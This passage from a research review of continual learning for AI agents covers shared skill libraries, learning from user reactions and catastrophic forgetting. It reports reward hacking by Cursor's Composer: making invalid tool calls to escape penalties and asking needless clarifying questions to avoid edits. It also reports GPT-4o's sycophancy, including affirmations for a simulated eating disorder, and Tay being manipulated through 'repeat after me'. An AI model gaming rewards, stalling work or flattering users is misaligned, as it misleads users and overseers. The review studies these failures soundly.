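Each owner's agent works through its own tasks with the current skill. A second model then prepares a commit, a term from Git, which programmers use to track changes to code. The commit contains a few edits to named rules in the skill and a summary of the failures behind them. Before the commit leaves the owner's system, one model replaces names, identifiers and other local details with placeholders, and another checks the text against a list of private values from the owner's data. With the replacement step, 81%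 of commits passed this check at the first attempt, compared with only 33% without it. Even a few rules that look general can therefore contain private details. The check can find only what is on the list, so it could miss a description that identifies somebody indirectly.

The central server merges the edits and sends the result to all the owners, who test it on their own tasks and return only their success rates. The server publishes the new version if the combined score is at least as high as before.

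Lan and colleagues tried this with ten data owners, three kinds of task and three models. In all nine combinations of task and model, the shared skill did better than the average owner learning alone, by 1.6 to 10.1 percentage points, with an average gain of 4.3. Pooling the data was usually slightly better than sharing the skill, with a median advantage of 0.8 points.

### Deciding which revisions to keep

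A bad revision does more damage when every agent receives it, so it matters that revisions are tested before they are adopted. All these systems do this, but they test different things. *WikiSkill* and *SkillCommit* develop skills from a single stream of tasks, not from many users, and their tests are more demanding than SkillClaw's nightly comparison.

*WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) keeps a revised skill only if it beats the best score so far on a separate set of validation tasks. Otherwise, it restores the old skill but records lessons from the attempt in a wiki, a set of linked notes on recurring failures, useful strategies and rejected revisions. The model that writes the next revision can read these notes. With Gemini-3.5-Flash, the average score over four benchmarks was 40.4% without skills, 48.7% with skills but no wiki, and 63.7% with both.

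*SkillCommit* (He and Yang, 2026) also tests whether a new general skill preserves earlier successes. When an agent fails a task, a teacher model that knows the answer writes a short correction without revealing it. The agent then has to solve the same task using the correction. Before the system merges several corrections into one broader skill, the agent has to use the broader skill alone to solve every task that those corrections had helped solve. If it fails any, the system narrows the skill or leaves the corrections separate. This guards against merging advice that is worded similarly but calls for different actions.

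A comparison on problems about airline rules shows the benefit. SkillCommit and an earlier method, ExpeL, each corrected 24 of the same model's wrong answers. But ExpeL also changed eight right answers to wrong ones, while SkillCommit changed none, so ExpeL's final score was 88% and SkillCommit's was 96%. Both WikiSkill and SkillCommit rely on tasks with known answers, which everyday requests to an assistant rarely have.

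Tests with known answers can also be wrong. *Coalition-Aware Skill Reliability for Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined a system that had accepted a new skill because its score rose by 0.006, although the standard error of each such estimate was about 0.004. Removing the skill made no detectable difference. An older skill in the collection accounted for most of the benefit.

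A skill that helps one model can harm another. Tang and colleagues found that skills developed with the small Qwen-3.5-4B cut Gemini-3.5-Flash's score on spreadsheet tasks from 50.5% to 18.1%. The skills contained workarounds for the small model's weaknesses, such as keeping Python commands to a single line, which stopped the stronger model from writing complete scripts. Skills from the larger Qwen-3.6-27B raised Gemini-3.5-Flash's score from 50.5% to 63.4%. A shared collection of skills therefore needs testing with each model that will use it. Tests that measure only task success will not catch harmful advice or unwanted goals passed along with a useful procedure.

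Filtering which discoveries are kept helps, though the gains can be small. *SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) let only reusable discoveries from successful work change its collection of skills, which raised scores on two programming benchmarks by 0.9 to 2.7 points compared with using no skills. A simpler method that turned finished sessions into skills without this filter lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score on one of the benchmarks from 51.7% to 47.6%.

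### Why copying can pay the copier and not the group

In SkillClaw, a central program selects what every agent reads, but agents with different owners would each have to choose between looking for a better procedure and copying another agent's. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers described a problem with leaving this choice to individuals. Copying helps the individual who copies but produces nothing new for others to copy, so if everyone copies, discoveries stop.

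In an invented example, 100 agents each need a procedure that works this week. An up-to-date procedure earns 10 points, and last week's earns none. An agent that searches always finds an up-to-date procedure but loses 4 points for searching, so it nets 6. An agent that copies loses no points, but it picks a peer at random and benefits only if that peer has searched.

If 99 agents search, the one copier earns 10 points and everybody else earns 6, so others have a reason to start copying. With 80 searchers, a copier earns about 8 points on average, and the group averages 6.4, its highest possible average. But copiers still earn more than searchers, so more agents give up searching. This continues until about 60 searchers are left, when copying also earns 6 and nobody gains by switching. The group's average is then 6 points, the same as if copying were impossible.

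### Searching, copying and acting on one budget

In September 2026, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques tested in *From Solo to Social Learning* whether language models handle this choice well. Each agent works on its own tasks and receives a reward only for those. In every round, it first chooses whether to revise one of its own skills, observe a peer, or skip learning. Observing a peer gives it the skill that the peer last used and the reward it earned. The agent then picks a skill from its library and acts.

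In each round, an agent has a budget of B tokens for deciding how to learn, learning, choosing a skill and acting. An agent that uses too many tokens deciding whom to copy may have none left for the task.

To compare groups fairly, Jha and colleagues add up the tokens that all the agents have spent and call the total C. J(π; C) is the average expected reward per agent once a group with policies π has spent that much. The social advantage at equal cost is

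ΔJ(C) = J(π_soc; C) − J(π_solo; C),

where the agents in the first group can observe peers and those in the second can't. Both groups have the same number of agents, so splitting the work among many agents can't by itself produce a positive result. The group pays for a discovery once, when one agent makes it, and after that only for copying and using it.

Reward per token is a different measure and is misleading on its own. Suppose the solo group reaches 60% accuracy after 10 million tokens and 62% after 15 million. A social group that reaches 60% after 10 million tokens and stops there gets more accuracy per token over its run, but only because it skipped the last and least productive part of the search. ΔJ at 10 million tokens is zero. Jha and colleagues call such a group more efficient but not more effective.

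### A simple algorithm gains, and three language models don't

The first experiment used a standard test called a bandit. Ten agents played for 100 rounds, and each could choose one of 25 options, or arms, per round. Each arm gave a reward that varied randomly around a fixed average, which the agents didn't know. The agents couldn't revise an arm, so the experiment tested only whether they benefited from what others had found. Each agent could use 4,096 tokens a round, and received no reward if it ran out before choosing an arm.

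Jha and colleagues first tested an algorithm that doesn't use a language model. It estimates each arm's average reward and adds a bonus for arms it has seldom tried, so that it keeps exploring. A social version uses the same rule to decide which peer to observe, if any. Over 100 rounds, the social version earned 25.68 more reward per agent than the solo version, with a standard error of 2.87 (p < 0.001), mostly because it found good arms sooner. This shows that the peers' choices contained useful information. But because the algorithm uses no tokens to make decisions, the result does not show that a language model could use this information without using too many tokens.

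Three language models then played the same game. The table shows the differences between agents that could observe peers and solo agents running on the same model. Standard errors follow the ± sign.

| Model | ΔJ(C), reward per round | Total reward | Reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +0.14 ± 0.33 | +1.5% | −29.6% ± 13.4 |
| Ministral-3-14B | +0.37 ± 0.34 | +4.0% | −41.8% ± 11.6 |
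| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.24 ± 0.45 | −20.7% | −51.9% ± 7.8 |

After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the differences at equal cost is statistically significant, and the fall in reward per token is significant only for GPT-OSS-20B (p < 0.01). The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that GPT-OSS-20B's agents wasted tokens and weaker evidence for the other two models, whose agents earned about as much reward as before but used more tokens.

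The agents mostly copied good options. For GPT-OSS-20B, the copied arm was better than the best one the agent had found itself in 93.2% of the pulls where the two could be compared. But the group soon settled on a few good arms and stopped looking for better ones, much as Rogers' argument predicts. Qwen3-14B also had trouble with its budget. Its social agents chose an arm in only 81.0% of rounds, compared with 98.1% for its solo agents.

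Jha and colleagues tested a separate fix for each fault, applying both fixes to solo and social groups. The first reserved half of the budget for choosing an arm, which increased the share of rounds completed among Qwen's social agents by 19.5 percentage points (p < 0.001). The second blocked observation in a random 15% of cases and made the agent try an arm it had neither used nor seen, if any remained. This increased the variety of arms in GPT-OSS-20B's social groups (p < 0.01).

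Each repair fixed its intended fault, but neither made social agents reliably better than solo agents given the same repair. Forced searching raised Ministral's average reward per round by 1.03 for solo agents but only 0.33 for social agents, and the social agents failed to finish their turn more often than before. A lack of exploration is therefore only part of the explanation. The agents also have to weigh what they have seen against what they have tried, using few enough tokens to finish their turn.

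### Skills that spread and descend from few ancestors

In the second experiment, agents could improve what they copied. The tasks came from IFBench, a benchmark whose answers must meet several requirements that a program can check. Jha and colleagues used two larger models, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5.3-Flash, in groups of five agents, with six groups for each condition. All agents started from the same skill file and had 49 rounds to revise it, using the same 100 training examples. The researchers measured the agents' accuracy on a separate set of 200 examples.

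At equal cost, social groups scored 0.14 percentage points higher than solo groups with GPT-OSS-120B (standard error 0.35) and 0.98 points higher with GLM-5.3-Flash (standard error 0.85). Neither difference is significant. GLM's social groups did lead by an average of 1.31 points over the course of learning (standard error 0.61), but the solo groups had nearly caught up by the end. In the social groups, GPT-OSS agents observed a peer in 36% of rounds and used about a third fewer tokens for learning than solo agents. Part of that saving comes from the experiment's design, since every new revision requires a test on 100 examples and a copied skill doesn't.

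Skills did pass from agent to agent and improve on the way. By the final round, 83% of the skills in use in GPT-OSS groups and 57% in GLM groups had been revised by one agent, then copied and revised again by another. But the final skills had few distinct ancestors. Jha and colleagues traced each one back to the first revision of the original file in its history. In a GPT-OSS group, the five final skills came from a single first revision on average, compared with 4.83 in solo groups. In GLM groups they came from 2.33, compared with five. Promising approaches that no agent copied early had usually disappeared by the end. Skills with a common ancestor can still differ, so these counts measure the loss of starting points better than the loss of variety in the final text.

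The timing of copying also matters, because peers need time to produce something worth copying. When GLM agents had exactly four observations each, spreading them over the whole run raised final accuracy by 2.42 points compared with using them all in the first ten rounds (p < 0.01). GPT-OSS showed a similar pattern, but it was not statistically significant.

Jha and colleagues also tested a rule that chose at random between revising and copying, instead of letting the language model choose. It reached about the same accuracy as solo learning with the same revision software, using roughly a quarter of the learning tokens. At equal cost, GLM scored 1.56 points higher with the random rule than with solo learning (p < 0.01, without correction for multiple comparisons). The models therefore seem to be weak at deciding when and whom to copy, which training might improve.

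### Why other systems report gains

These results look hard to square with the gains from shared and evolving skills elsewhere, but the studies compare different things.

| Study | Comparison | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | The same agents on the first day | +6.3 to +11.8 |
| Lan and colleagues | Data owners learning alone | +1.6 to +10.1 |
| Tang and colleagues | The same model without skills | +12.3 to +23.9 |
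| He and Yang | The same model without skills | +19.6 to +32.7 |
| Jha and colleagues, skill files | Equally many solo learners at equal token cost | +0.1 and +1.0, not significant |

Comparing agents' results with those from the first day, or with those of agents without skills, measures the benefit of learning from experience, and agents learning alone would improve by that measure too. SkillClaw had no comparison group of users whose agents revised their skills separately, so its results can't show how much of the improvement came from sharing. Its scores also don't count the tokens used for revising and checking skills each night. He and Yang likewise acknowledge that they don't compare the total resources each method uses to build skills.

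FedSkillGit does use solo learners as a baseline, and its advantage over them may be real without contradicting Jha and colleagues' findings. Its data owners have different tasks, so each contributes evidence that the others lack. In the skill-file experiment, all the agents trained on the same 100 examples, so copying a peer saved effort but added no new data. Real users are more like FedSkillGit's data owners than like those agents.

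Sharing could also have a larger advantage at scale. If five solo learners split the resources used by a group of five, each can do a fifth of the group's search. If a thousand users shared one nightly revision, each solo learner in the same comparison would get a thousandth of the resources, probably too little to discover anything. Central revision also avoids part of Rogers' problem, because users keep bringing new tasks whether or not their agents copy. But it may still reduce variety, because agents that all follow the same procedure produce similar sessions, and a better procedure that none of them tries will never reach the evolver.

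SkillClaw's simulation could test much of this by adding a condition in which eight users each keep a private collection, with the same nightly revision and the same total number of tokens as the group that shares.

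## How do systems in use learn from the people they serve?

In SkillClaw, users' sessions change the instructions that agents read, but not the model. A company can also train the model on those sessions, so that a rating, a correction or an irritated reply changes its weights. Most products still learn from their users only by updating text such as an agent's instructions, if they learn at all, and the clearest exception is a coding assistant.

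### What is in use

Wilf-Townsend (2025) reported in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that, as of 18 December 2025, several laboratories offered memory features that carry information about a user into new sessions. Anthropic's Claude also wrote itself summaries during long sessions. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, updated its Tab model several times a day. No laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use.

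The largest companies were still selling numbered versions a year later. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight models that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba released between 9 and 18 November 2026. One of them, Claude Fable 5.2, has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so information about the five months before its release has to come from a search tool or a document in its context window.

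OpenAI periodically retrains ChatGPT's models while people are using them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year. Each update combined many small changes to the training. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not count new versions like these as continual learning.

Written instructions change more often. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in the series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, describes an early form of shared memory in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, where several copies working on one task can share a file called CLAUDE.md. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) trained one model to read records of a second model's attempts and rewrite the second model's instructions for new tasks. This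 helped on most of the unfamiliar kinds of task they tried, all of them simulated. The second model's weights stayed frozen, so what it had learned was in the instructions, where anyone could read it.

Some narrow products go further. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (22 June 2026) reported that MVTec, which makes industrial vision software, had developed a continual-learning feature for factories whose production conditions change. Models that rewrite their own weights remain experimental. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (26 November 2026) described one whose best edit raised its accuracy on mathematics problems by 6.6 points. The newspaper found no independent replication, and the gains did not build up because every session restarted from the original weights.

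### From a reply to a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a score, and users rarely give one. A company can ask for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but many people ignore the buttons. It can check whether a programmer accepts a suggested edit and keeps it in the code. It can look at the user's next message, since someone who asks the same question again was probably unhappy with the first answer. All of these signals are ambiguous. A user may stop writing because the answer was good or because she has given up, and a programmer may keep an edit he never read.

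Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, built a system that learns from the next message. They tested it on OpenClaw, the personal assistant software used in SkillClaw, with language models playing the users. One simulated user was a student who wanted help with mathematics homework without appearing to have used AI. Suppose the assistant solves a problem using bold type, a numbered list and a boxed answer, and the student asks for ordinary sentences instead. The system turns this exchange into an update as follows:

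1. The server that runs the model receives the student's request for a revision and records it as the reaction to the previous reply.
2. A second model, the judge, reads the reply and the reaction several times. Each time it votes +1, −1 or 0, and the majority vote becomes the reward. Here it would be −1.
3. The judge decides whether the reaction contains a usable correction. "Thanks, looks good" doesn't, but the student's message does, so the judge condenses it into a hint, such as "write plain sentences without formatting".
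4. The system adds the hint to the original request and calculates how likely the model would now be to write each part of its old reply.
5. After every 16 samples, a training step adjusts the weights using both the reward and the hints. The server switches to the new weights between requests, so users don't have to wait.

The reward applies to the whole reply, while the hint indicates which parts to change. For each token v among the model's likeliest choices at a given point in the reply, the system calculates an advantage

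A(v) = w(v) · clip(log p_hint(v) − log p(v), −C, C).

Here p(v) is the token's probability without the hint, p_hint(v) is its probability with the hint, and w(v) is its share of the total probability of those most likely choices. The clip function limits the difference to the range from −C to C, and C was 1 in the homework experiment.

Suppose the hint lowers the probability of the marker that starts bold type from 0.6 to 0.05. The difference in logarithms is about −2.5, which the clip raises to −1. If the most likely choices together cover nearly all the probability, w is about 0.6 and the advantage is about −0.6, so training makes bold type less likely even when no hint is present. If the hint raises the probability of a plain word such as "She" from 0.1 to 0.5, the clip reduces the difference from 1.6 to 1, and the advantage is about +0.1. Without the clip, one badly written hint could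 produce a very large change.

The judge can also propose several hints. The system then picks the one that keeps the largest share of the model's most likely tokens likely, because hints that pull the model far from its usual wording make training unstable.

Wang and colleagues also simulated a teaching assistant who wanted marking comments of at least 100 tokens and a teacher who wanted friendly phrases such as "well done!". None of the three simulated users mentioned these preferences in their opening message. The table shows how many sessions the AI assistant needed before its first reply met the user's preference in three sessions in a row. Mem0 and Cognee are memory programs that don't change the model's weights.

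| Method | One model for all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Rewards only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Training the weights was faster than keeping notes only when the three users shared a model. With separate models, the two methods were level on average, and the student's assistant learned more slowly through its weights (19.2 sessions) than with Mem0 (13.4). The three users wanted different things from different tasks, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when users of one model want opposite things from the same task. A single line of text could express each of these preferences, so 15 sessions seems slow for the memory programs too, and a better memory program might have beaten both.

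Success is measured by style and length, not by whether the mathematics is right. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes the homework case as arguably an example of learning under poor incentives. The student is satisfied when the work doesn't look AI-written, and the reward doesn't depend on whether he learns any mathematics or misleads his teacher.

Often users give no reaction for a system to learn from. In *Self-Evolving Agents Through Privileged Retrospective Distillation*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that agents rarely improve from the experience they gather in use, because a typical task leaves one record and no correct answer to compare it with. Their method has the model reassess each action using information about how the task turned out and what happened in similar tasks, then trains it towards those better-informed judgements. Scores rose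 by up to 59.7% relative to the original model, but results on search questions barely changed from round to round. The tests used standard benchmarks and involved no real users.

### A new version every five hours

Cursor trains Composer, a model that writes and edits code, on the reactions of real users. The company's post *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 26 March 2026) describes how it updates the model.

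Suppose a programmer asks Composer to fix a bug, and it changes three lines. Software in the editor records whether she keeps the change and whether her next message is a complaint. Cursor's servers convert this record into a reward and combine it with others, which together cover billions of tokens per cycle. The training program then adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor tests the new checkpoint, including on CursorBench, a benchmark of real programming work, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so by evening the programmer may be using a model that her morning's work helped train.

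The speed matters because training works best on data from the model's current version. Older data includes mistakes that the model may no longer make. Jackson and colleagues add that users' reactions are so noisy that each update needs a very large batch of them, which favours companies with many users.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one. Edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give margins of error or the number of users. The first two measures are also close to the reactions that Cursor rewards, so they are better evidence that the training achieved its immediate aim than that the code improved.

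Composer also found ways to earn reward without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer was never penalized for one. If attempting a hard task would earn an average reward of −0.4, Composer did better by making an invalid call and receiving no reward or penalty. It learned to do this on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

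The other exploit involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask a question whenever an edit looked risky. Asking is often right, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too often, and the share of replies containing edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall in its monitoring and changed the reward.

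Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users want their work done and complain if it isn't. Each exploit then serves as a bug report. This is a fair point about failures that users notice, but it doesn't cover an edit that works but leaves a security hole. The programmer keeps the edit and Composer gets a positive reward, usually within an hour, but the hole may not be discovered until months later.

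### Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known example of users corrupting a system that learns from them. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 for Americans aged 18 to 24, and users soon got it to post racist and other offensive messages. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets.

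In a statement that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Microsoft said it had prepared Tay with filters, user studies and stress tests, and had expected it to improve through contact with more people. The company blamed some users for a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but didn't explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported a common suspicion that when a user told Tay to "repeat after me", it repeated the phrase that followed and added it to its vocabulary.

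A chatbot that repeats whatever it hears can post offensive messages without learning anything, and blocking the command to repeat would stop it. Tay would have been learning if it also stored the phrases, and it could then have used them later with people who had taken no part in the attack. Tay is good evidence that strangers will try to corrupt a public chatbot, but without an account of the mechanism from Microsoft, it is weaker evidence about how learning systems fail.

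### When approval and benefit differ

In April 2025, OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary ChatGPT users, and released it to everyone by 25 April. Nobody had attacked the model, but the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it sought to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. According to OpenAI, it confirmed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, recounts a test in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about going hungry, which ChatGPT supplied.

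OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, combined to produce this. The ratings were a new reward signal, and together with the other changes they weakened the main one, which had been keeping flattery in check. An invented example shows how that can happen. A user asks for an opinion on his plan to leave his job and open a café. One possible reply points out that the rent is higher than the expected takings, and the other praises his courage. Suppose the main reward signal, which takes account of accuracy, gives the honest reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. Half of users would give the honest reply a thumbs-up, and nine in ten would give one to the flattering reply. If ratings have weight w in the total, the average rewards are

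honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w

With w at 0.2, the honest reply scores 0.74 and the flattering one 0.58. With w at 0.5, they score 0.65 and 0.70, and training starts to favour flattery. The order reverses when w passes about 0.43, although neither reply has changed and the main signal still scores the honest one higher. The user rates the reply within seconds, but the café fails a year later, when he can no longer rate it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the matter, likewise blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

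OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The update did well in automated tests of behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it, but this should have carried little weight, because a model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the users' positive response, a decision it later called wrong.

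By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something had gone wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when the A/B results are good.

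Composer's exploits and the GPT-4o update's flattery both arose because training raised the measured reaction in ways its designers had not intended. Cursor had the easier problem, because a programmer notices immediately when an edit is missing, while someone who enjoys flattery may never find out that the advice was bad.

### What users can teach

Users still provide information that developers can't easily get elsewhere. Jackson and colleagues note that Cursor can simulate a programmer's computer far better than it can simulate the programmer. Real users also bring current tasks, including software and company rules that didn't exist when the model's original training ended. When an attempt fails, the error messages and complaints that follow often show what went wrong. Wang and colleagues found that reactions from programs are useful in the same way. Rewarding individual steps as well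 as the final result raised a tool-using agent's score from 0.19 to 0.25, though an agent that operated a graphical interface gained only from 0.31 to 0.33.

Frequent updates can also correct mistakes quickly. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that when an agent behaves badly in a situation nobody foresaw, its developer could soon retrain it on that case. This might be more reliable than the usual practice of adding a line to the system prompt, though the post cautions that methods that teach skills well may not teach values equally well. Frequent updates can also spread errors quickly. The flattering version of GPT-4o was fully released for about three days before OpenAI began to withdraw it. A model updated every five hours could go through 14 versions in that time, each trained on users' reactions to the one before.

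A model can also learn to suit a particular person or workplace. After the withdrawal, OpenAI acknowledged that one default personality can't suit 500 million people, and promised a choice of personalities and more ways for users to adjust them. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, whose code often follows its own conventions. An organisation's programmers share a codebase and can check one another's work, but an assistant that adapts to one person learns only from that person's reactions. If that person prefers flattery, no other user's complaints will correct the assistant.

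## Why do models forget when they are updated, and what prevents it?

Training a model on one day's user data can damage abilities that no one needed that day. The weights that Cursor adjusts to improve Composer's edits also produce everything else Composer does, and a day's data may contain nothing about, for example, an old programming language that a few customers still use.

In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a one, such as 1 + 6 and 9 + 1, until it got them all right. They then trained it on the 17 sums that include a two. It learned these too, but after a single round of training on the twos it could no longer answer the ones. At first it even got worse at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belong to both sets. They tried different network sizes, smaller training steps and holding some connections fixed,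 but none of these solved the problem. The forgetting was catastrophic only when the network learned the two sets one after the other rather than together.

### A model with one weight

Forgetting can occur even in a model with a single weight, w. Training reduces a loss, which measures how wrong the model's outputs are. Suppose the loss is (w − 1)² on task A and (w + 1)² on task B. Training on A moves w to 1, where A's loss is 0. Training on B then moves w to −1, and A's loss rises to (−1 − 1)² = 4. B's loss does not include the error on A, so the rise in A's loss does not affect the training.

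Adding a penalty of (w − 1)² while training on B keeps w closer to 1. The total loss is then 2w² + 2, which is smallest at w = 0, where each task has a loss of 1. Multiplying the penalty by a number λ moves the result to w = (λ − 1)/(λ + 1). With λ = 3, w settles at 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.25 on A and 2.25 on B. Researchers call this tradeoff between keeping old knowledge (stability) and learning new things (plasticity) the stability-plasticity dilemma.

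The dilemma is this severe only because the model has one weight and no input that distinguishes the tasks. Suppose it also has a second weight v, multiplied by an input that is 1 during A and −1 during B, so that the losses become (w + v − 1)² and (w − v + 1)². If both weights start at zero, training on A moves each of them to 0.5. Training on B then moves w to 0 and v to 1, and both losses are 0. Progress on B doesn't undo progress on A because the two tasks now change the weights in perpendicular directions. A large model has billions of weights, and the prompt usually gives some clue about the task, so there are often weight values that work for both tasks, but ordinary training on B does nothing to steer the model toward them.

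Keeping everything isn't always the right aim. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) questions a common assumption in this research, that a lifelong learner should come as close as possible to a model trained on all its tasks together. If B has permanently replaced A, as when a tax rate changes, w = −1 is correct and the compromise at 0 is wrong.

### Measuring forgetting

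The standard measure is backward transfer, which David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato introduced in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017). A model learns T tasks one after another. Write R(j, i) for its accuracy on task i just after it has finished training on task j. Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on the earlier tasks between the time the model learned them and the end:

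BWT = [1/(T − 1)] · Σ [R(T, i) − R(i, i)], summed over i = 1, …, T − 1

Suppose a model learns three tasks in sequence. By the end, its accuracy has fallen from 90% to 60% on the first task and from 80% to 78% on the second. Backward transfer, the average change in accuracy on the earlier tasks, is (−30 − 2)/2 = −16 percentage points. A positive value would mean that later training had improved average accuracy on those tasks.

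A model that learns nothing scores 0 on backward transfer, so the score means little without the accuracy on the new tasks. It also doesn't measure how performance changes during training. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) cites earlier work in which tests after every training step revealed temporary forgetting that tests at the end of each task had missed. A company that releases a new version every few hours could release a model while it is temporarily worse at earlier tasks.

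### Replaying old data

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples from old tasks into the new training data. In the one-weight example, training on equal amounts of data from A and B has the same effect as the penalty, and w settles at 0.

*A Unified and General Framework for Continual Learning* (2024) compares methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The model learns a few classes at a time, and each replay method can store 500 old examples. The table shows backward transfer in percentage points. In the first column, the model chooses among all ten classes. In the second, it is given the task each photograph belongs to and chooses only among that task's classes.

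| Method | All classes | Task known |
|---|---|---|
| Training on new data only | −96.4 | −46.2 |
| Replay | −45.4 | −3.5 |
| Replay that also preserves old outputs | −22.4 | −4.7 |

The third method stores the model's original outputs along with the examples and trains the model to keep reproducing those outputs. Replay becomes less effective as the stored examples have to cover more material. On CIFAR-100, 500 examples are only about five for each of the 100 classes, and backward transfer with ordinary replay was −74.8 when the model had to choose among all the classes.

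Replay needs old data, which a developer may not have. A company that adapts somebody else's model rarely has the text used for pretraining, and it may have promised to delete its customers' conversations. The model can instead generate examples of what it learned earlier and train on those, but they will include its mistakes. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method uses stored examples to check each update, and alters the update if it would raise the loss on them. Models trained this way forgot less than models trained with a penalty on changes to important weights, but the method has to calculate a gradient for every previous task at each step.

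### Protecting important weights

James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed that alternative, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). It needs no old data once a task is over. While the model learns task B, EWC minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) · Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ_i is the current value of weight i, θ*_i is its value at the end of task A, and L_B is the loss on task B. F_i, the Fisher information, estimates how much the weight matters for A. To calculate it, the developer runs the model on A's data and averages the squared gradient of the log-probability of the model's outputs with respect to that weight. If F_i is 10 for one weight and 0.1 for another, the penalty for moving the first away from its old value is a hundred times the penalty for moving the second by the same amount. Training on B therefore mostly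 changes weights that matter little for A.

EWC roughly triples the storage needed during training, because the developer must store each weight's old value and importance alongside its current value. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the original study using small networks that recognise scrambled or rotated handwritten digits. They confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting and makes learning new tasks slightly less efficient.

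In *From Weights to Features*, Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) observe that penalties on changing important weights tend to underperform in language models. They argue that a single weight in these models contributes to many unrelated abilities, so one importance score per weight is too crude to isolate the knowledge that needs protecting. They propose breaking the model's internal activity down into more specific features and penalising changes to those instead.

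### Adding weights and leaving the old ones alone

Another approach is to freeze the original weights and train additional ones. The most common version for language models is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For example, a layer might have a 4,096 × 4,096 table of weights, W, containing about 16.8 million weights. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin tables, one 4,096 × 16 and the other 16 × 4,096, whose product is added to W. Together, the thin tables contain about 131,000 weights, or 0.8% as many as W. Removing their product restores the original model exactly.

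If each task has its own addition, training one addition can't overwrite another. But the system then has to identify the current task, and what it learns in one addition doesn't improve the others. If a developer trains the same addition on one task after another, later training can overwrite what it learned from earlier tasks, and the model's original abilities can suffer while the addition is in use.

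*A Deafening Silence* (2026) identifies another weak point, the model's output embeddings. These are rows of weights, one for each token, that the model uses to calculate how likely that token is to come next. Suppose a developer continues training an English-speaking model on Korean text. Each training step raises the probability of the correct Korean token and slightly lowers that of all the others, including English tokens that never appear in the text. The resulting pushes on the English rows are tiny, but they all go the same way. Adam, the algorithm that usually adjusts the weights, divides each push by its typical recent size, so a steady push of 0.0001 produces as large a step as a steady push of 0.1, and the English rows drift far from where they started.

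In tests on models with up to 1.4 billion weights, freezing different parts of the model showed that forgetting was concentrated in these rows. A small change to the optimiser removed between 39.4% and 67.9% of the forgetting in seven settings, across models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. In an eighth setting, training was unstable. Combining the optimiser change with replay removed 79.8% of the forgetting when a Qwen model learned from Korean text. Allowing the output layer to change during LoRA training increased forgetting 23-fold, which the optimiser change also countered. Repairing the rows after training recovered less than 5% of the loss. The optimiser change takes unusually little compute, but it addresses only forgetting that arises when new data leaves out much of the vocabulary. A model could still lose the ability to do arithmetic even if its new training data used all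 the same words.

### Updating some parts more slowly

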